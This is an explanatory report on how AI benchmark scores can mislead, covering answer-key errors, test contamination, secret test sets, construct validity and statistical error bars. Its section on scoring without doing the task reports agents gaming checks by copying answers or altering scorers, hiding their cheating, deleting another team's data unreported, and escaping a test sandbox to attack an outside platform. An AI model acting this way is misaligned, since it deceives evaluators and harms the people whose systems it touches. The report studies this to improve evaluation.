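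A study of medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026), took more precautions. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 questions without seeing the tested models' answers, and a second reviewer had to defend the answer key against each objection. The reviewer upheld 125 objections. Without those questions, all 12 models gained two to three points and their ranking hardly changed. But 552 of the 612 questions were ones that all the models had missed or on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing questions from such a group tends to raise scores even if the objections are mistaken. This is a good reason to have people check such objections, as Epoch AI did.

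### Items the model has seen before

Contamination usually starts when a developer collects training data from the internet, where test questions appear in the published benchmark, in papers that quote them and in online discussions. A model trained on this text may memorise an answer or remember enough to make the question easier. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a test unaided and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of the items. It will score 68%, because it also correctly answers the memorised items that it could not have solved.

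OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each report, the model receives the code as it was before the repair and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The projects are public, so the original programmers' solutions are too.

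OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. In a later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description did not mention, such as the name of a new function. Others checked fixes for different bugs. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark should have trouble scoring much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

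But some models did know details that were missing from the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 problems from memory, contamination raised its score by 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months.

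OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the task. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier. This shows that the models had seen those problems in training, but the test did not measure how much that raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of leakage.

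Errors in a benchmark's answer key can help detect contamination. A model that had memorised MMLU's key would repeat its mistakes, and none of the 12 models did so on the 63 questions that Yue and Vance resolved. This doesn't rule out memorisation elsewhere in the test, because these questions were chosen as ones where every model disagreed with the key.

### Keeping the items secret

FrontierMath's problems are almost all private, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of them. In the old Tier 4, Epoch AI gave OpenAI 28 of the 48 test problems with their solutions and withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Pro on the 28, the model should have done better on those than on the withheld problems. Over two runs it did worse, solving three of the 28 and five of the 20. This is a small sample and isn't evidence about later models. But if Astra's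 98% includes the withheld problems, OpenAI's access can't explain much of that score, because a model that made only one mistake must have done about equally well on both groups.

In July, NIST (2026) announced a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that gives developers no access to the test items. It uses the sequestered design of the old face recognition tests. Organisations with unpublished data can supply a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same metrics. The first three tasks are for models that interpret images, and come from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

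The programme is still very small. According to the road map by NIST (2026), it started with results from one model, and no others seem to have appeared since testing opened in August. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. For now, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor result can decline to take part.

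Secrecy also makes wrong answers harder to find. Anyone can check MMLU's questions, but few people could check FrontierMath's, and many of the errors in FrontierMath lasted for more than a year. A secret test therefore needs an independent audit of its answer key.

Keeping test items secret makes it unlikely that high scores come from memorised answers, but it does not necessarily keep a test useful for longer. The few private tests that Akhtar and colleagues studied were about as saturated as the public ones.

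### Scoring without doing the task

An AI agent, a model that can run programs and use other tools, has more ways to cheat than a model that only answers questions. Suppose the highway department gives an agent 1,000 bridge photographs and a scoring program. The agent might score 100% without examining any photographs, either by finding the engineers' verdicts in another folder and copying them or by changing the scoring program to accept any answer.

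Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes an automatic check by taking a shortcut. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for passing such checks, and if a shortcut passes, training makes the agent more likely to use it. The hidden tests in SWE-bench are also automatic checks, and they examine the finished code, not how the agent arrived at it. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent finds information during a test that it would not have in the real situation. This can happen even if the agent's training data contained none of the test items.

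Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses another model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated. When asked about it afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

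Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, includes a reward hacking benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The benchmark covers 20 models from different developers and gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report this.

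| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, but some smaller differences may be noise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private and pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

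These rates suggest which models' runs an evaluator should read most carefully before accepting a score. They can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because an agent that cheats in half of Gray Swan's scenarios may never cheat on a mathematics test that offers no shortcut, and could cheat constantly on a badly protected programming test.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6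 Astra did so in none.

A model can take a shortcut without cheating. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark meant to show whether models learn from experience. A model plays an obscure board game ten times, taking notes as it goes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two games. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it avoid much of the game's planning, such as managing fatigue and travelling efficiently.

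Astra had broken no rule, and Epoch AI called its approach legitimate. The score was correct but no longer measured what Epoch AI wanted, so Epoch AI banned the card on September 22. It re-ran three other leading models without the card and kept the scores of older ones, after experiments suggested that the ban made little difference to models other than Astra. The best human player had also used the card, in a study that ended a month before the ban, so new models are now compared with a human record set under easier rules.

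### Reviewing the benchmarks

Epoch AI has since begun to publish Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. A review can end in one of three verdicts: "Verified", "Flawed" or not enough information.

Generality Labs, an outside organisation that Epoch AI hired, had earlier audited EBR-bench. The auditors examined whether the game worked as designed and whether the set-up gave models a fair chance to show that they could learn. They praised the game and found a software bug, which Epoch AI fixed, but thought the note-taking arrangements held the models back. Epoch AI accepted much of their reasoning but declined most of the proposed changes, partly because it wanted to measure how well models organise their own notes. The auditors had no standard format yet and did not issue a verdict. In October,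 Generality Labs gave a "Verified" verdict to another of Epoch AI's benchmarks, Chess Puzzles.

In the round of reviews that Mantell and Stewart reported on October 23, one benchmark was "Verified" and three were "Flawed". Four more got no verdict because there was too little information to judge them. Four verdicts are too few to estimate how common flaws are, especially if the reviewers did not choose the benchmarks at random.

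## What a correct score is evidence for: the debate over validity

A score of 80% shows only that a model answered 80% of a test's items correctly. Developers usually want to claim more, for example that the model is good at reasoning. How much the score supports that claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is a widely used test of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". In a typical problem, a baker might make three trays of 12 rolls and sell 20 of them, and the model has to work out how many are left. This takes reasoning, but also reading the question correctly and doing the arithmetic, so a new model may score higher than an old one only because it is better at arithmetic.

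### From a score to an ability

A developer whose model's score on such a test rises from 60% to 80% has to define reasoning before announcing progress in it. The meaning of the 20-point gain depends on whether reasoning is solving school problems or following any logical argument.

The items also have to represent the ability being tested. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compared tests of "general" ability to the museum in a Sesame Street book where everything in the world is supposed to be on display. The museum has rooms for a few arbitrary categories, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that benchmarks are also finite, so none can represent something as broad as "language understanding".

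Tests of people can partly get around this problem because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. AI models don't reliably follow this pattern. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports results from adapted parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 99.9th percentile for verbal comprehension and the 10th for perceptual reasoning, where every other model tested was below the 1st. These models date from 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the gap still shows why it is risky to interpret a model's score as if a person had earned it.

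Next, the result has to hold beyond the items tested, so a model that solves 80% of these problems should solve about 80% of similar ones. Finally, a model with a higher score has to show more of the ability in actual use. A model may solve tidy word problems and still be no help to a baker whose order book has missing entries. In its comment to NIST, Princeton University's group mentioned a growing number of field reports that AI agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks.

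### The review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark designers address all of these points. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

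| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
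| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions that did exist to be contested, including that of "harmlessness".

Designers also used convenience sampling, which means choosing items because they are easy to get. In 12.3% of cases they used no other method. The article describes the share that used it at all in two ways, which give either 27.0% or 39.3%. Bean and colleagues cite a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so the results may not predict how a model handles harder numbers.

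The review ends with eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability being tested, state what the definition leaves out, and check whether other skills affect the score. If a test demands a strict answer format, for instance, they can test separately whether models can produce that format. They should choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, explain the limits of any data they reuse, and hold some items back in case of contamination. They should report statistical uncertainty, study the models' mistakes, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure. Studying mistakes takes little effort once the test has been run. If most failures on GSM8K are slips in arithmetic, for example, the test is largely measuring arithmetic.

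Bean and colleagues considered GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they objected to treating it as a test of logical reasoning. A test's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages also reflect only what designers wrote down. A test may be sound even if its designers never defended it, although an outsider would then have no way of knowing that.

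### Tests with the same label and tests with different ones

Another way to check a test is to compare its results with those of other tests. Two good vocabulary tests should rank the same pupils in much the same order, a property called convergent validity. A vocabulary test should agree less with a test of running speed, which is called discriminant validity.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) applied both ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, comprising 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Social scientists normally compare a new test with one they have already validated, but AI has few such tests. The researchers therefore gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a shared label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", and compared all the tests under each label.

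The group mainly compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Scores on different tests have no common unit, and some bias tests report a gap between demographic groups instead of a share of correct answers. A rank correlation avoids this problem. It is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The group dropped four saturated benchmarks, on which the best model scored barely higher than the median one, because rankings mean little when scores hardly differ. Another four produced rankings that disagreed with those from HELM, an earlier large collection of benchmark results, probably because models formatted their answers differently. The group dropped these too, leaving 48. The evidence against the second four is weak, since the comparison with HELM covered only three models, whose order could easily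 change by chance.

Safety tests with the same label often gave conflicting results. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between tests were close to zero or negative. A good result on one bias test therefore gives a buyer little evidence of how the model would do on another. The tests aren't necessarily bad, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

Among capability tests, the labels made little difference. Rankings on knowledge tests agreed with rankings on reasoning tests about as well as reasoning tests agreed with each other. Only summarization rankings differed from the rest. Desai and colleagues also used item response theory to predict individual answers, once with a single ability for each pair of benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. Separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 for pairs of one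 knowledge test and one reasoning test, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests, on a measure that runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction).

Knowledge and reasoning may still be different abilities, even if models that score well on one tend to score well on the other. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, the tallest also tend to know the most words, because both height and vocabulary increase with age. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. The knowledge and reasoning labels add little when ranking such a mixed group, but they may still matter to a buyer choosing between two models of similar strength.

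The method can detect a real difference. Refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests check whether it also turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, as one would expect if some models are more cautious overall.

In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label for what they were supposed to measure. Tests that use a language model to judge free-form answers formed a separate group.

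The group also found a problem with BBQ, which is often the only bias test in recent commercial launch reports. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. The correlation between model rankings by BBQ accuracy and rankings on reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than the correlation with rankings on other bias tests. A model's "bias" score could therefore improve because the model reasons better, even if its gender bias hasn't changed.

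### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST has worked on how to generalize from the items in a test to similar items. Its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of items that the benchmark's items are supposed to come from.

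The two quantities need different error bars. Both are uncertain because language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, but generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the designers could have picked other questions.

Suppose a model looks at 400 bridge photographs. On 320 of them it has a 95% chance of being right, and on the other 80 it has a 20% chance, so its expected score is 80%. Let pᵢ be its chance of being right on photograph i, n the number of photographs and K the number of runs on each. The squared standard errors are

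benchmark accuracy: average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nK)

generalized accuracy: variance of pᵢ / n + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nK)

| Runs per photograph | Standard error of benchmark accuracy | Standard error of generalized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 0.1 points | 1.5 points |

More runs can make benchmark accuracy as precise as anyone likes, but generalized accuracy will have an error of at least 1.5 points unless the department adds photographs. So two models can differ significantly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that they differ on similar questions. NIST's *New Report* says that evaluators often give one accuracy figure without saying whether it is benchmark or generalized accuracy.

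Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, it applies the logistic formula from item response theory to each item, with a slope of 1. It estimates the AI models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. If even the strongest AI models fail an item, its estimated difficulty rises, and an AI model that solves items most others fail gets a higher estimated ability. The method is "mixed" because it gives each AI model a fixed ability but treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a larger population. The evaluator estimates an AI model's generalized accuracy by averaging its chance of success over that population.

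Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). On GPQA-Diamond, the method gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower error bars. The error bars are narrower because the method makes extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between items. If those assumptions are wrong, the error bars may be misleading, though the method includes some ways to check the assumptions.

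The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. So a model that solves questions marked "expert" has not necessarily solved the questions that are hardest for models.

The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Some table questions were much harder than others, while the logic questions were closer in difficulty. The models also answered repeated table questions more consistently than repeated logic questions, so their failures on the tables are easier to plan for.

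All of this strengthens the inference from a benchmark's items to similar items. It doesn't define the ability being tested, and it can't show that a higher score means better work in practice. It also assumes that the items resemble a random sample from the wider population, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. If the designers of a mathematics test chose unusually tidy problems, generalized accuracy describes how well a model would do on other tidy problems.

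### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but still defends their use. In an institute essay introducing his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test data away, but they put it on the internet and used it thousands of times, and the field still advanced. Hardt argues that this happened because models' rankings carry over to new data even though their scores don't.

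His main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was central to image recognition research in the 2010s. The version researchers used most has 1,000 categories, including 147 kinds of dog. It has obvious faults. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. Under one common scoring rule, a model gets five guesses, but for a photograph of a dog in a street, five sensible guesses may all count as wrong because the answer key lists a different breed.

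*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built by repeating the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on one of them, but the models' ranking hardly changed. On an easier version, the best models' scores fell by a point or less, and none of the top 13 moved by more than one place.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much more extreme change. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but with a different set of 1,000 categories. The pictures came from the web, and software labeled them by matching captions to category names, with no human checking. They then used the new data to train, from scratch, nine network designs from the ImageNet period, the earliest being AlexNet (2012). They gave every design the same budget for adjusting its settings, to avoid steering the results toward the ranking they already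 knew.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the relative gains matched closely, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. If researchers had spent the decade competing on ImageNot, they would probably have favoured the same designs. The corrections to FrontierMath also fit Hardt's view, because they raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

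This is good evidence that a flawed benchmark can guide research, which was one of the 2016 plan's aims, but weaker evidence about practical use. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested models on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals in pictures from automatic cameras. On several, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against assuming that their result makes scores valid measures of a model's capability.

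### Why language models weaken the defence

Hardt gives three reasons why the old stability may not last. The first is that evaluators no longer control the training data. Everyone in the ImageNet competition could train on the same photographs, whereas each language model developer uses its own mixture of data. A weaker model may score higher than a stronger one because its training data included more material similar to the test.

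Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the effect with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. With the models as released, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, agreement rose to about 88% and improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics tests, using a method that needs no separate training data.

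Equal preparation makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's "potential" rather than what it can do now. Potential matters to a company that plans to train the model further, while someone who uses a chatbot as sold cares about its current ability. The models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the result holds for the largest models.

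Another difficulty is combining a language model's results across many tasks. Hardt compares this to an election, in which each task is a voter that ranks the candidates. If model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third, A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models are then added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this reversal, but the result then depends on how each task is scaled and weighted.

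The last problem is that people may become unable to judge the answers of models that are better than they are. Evaluators can use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias with some human judgements, but when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, they can save at most half of the human work. The problem is less serious for tasks such as programming, where software can check much of the result. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are broken but fixable.

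### What a ranking can say about progress

Even a perfectly reliable ranking would answer only part of the National Science and Technology Council's question. Suppose the best AI system of 2021 ranks above the best of 2016, and the best of 2026 ranks above both. AI has clearly improved, but the ranking doesn't show by how much, or whether progress was faster in the first five years or the second. The order would be the same if the three systems could do 50%, 51% and 52% of some kind of work, or 5%, 50% and 95%.

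If engineers classify the same bridge photographs and are ranked alongside the programs, the highway department can find out in which year programs overtook them. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had a human baseline, so this information is often missing. The comparison also can't show how far behind the engineers the programs were before that year or how far ahead they are now.

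Ranks don't show how far apart models are. Relative gains matched on ImageNet and ImageNot, which suggests that these distances can sometimes carry over between datasets too, but that experiment covered nine model designs in one field. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates distances between general-purpose models, but its estimates depend on the curve it assumes.

Several metrics on the plan's list, such as risk and economic impact, also need to be measured in absolute terms. For example, the safest of ten models may still be too dangerous for a hospital to use.
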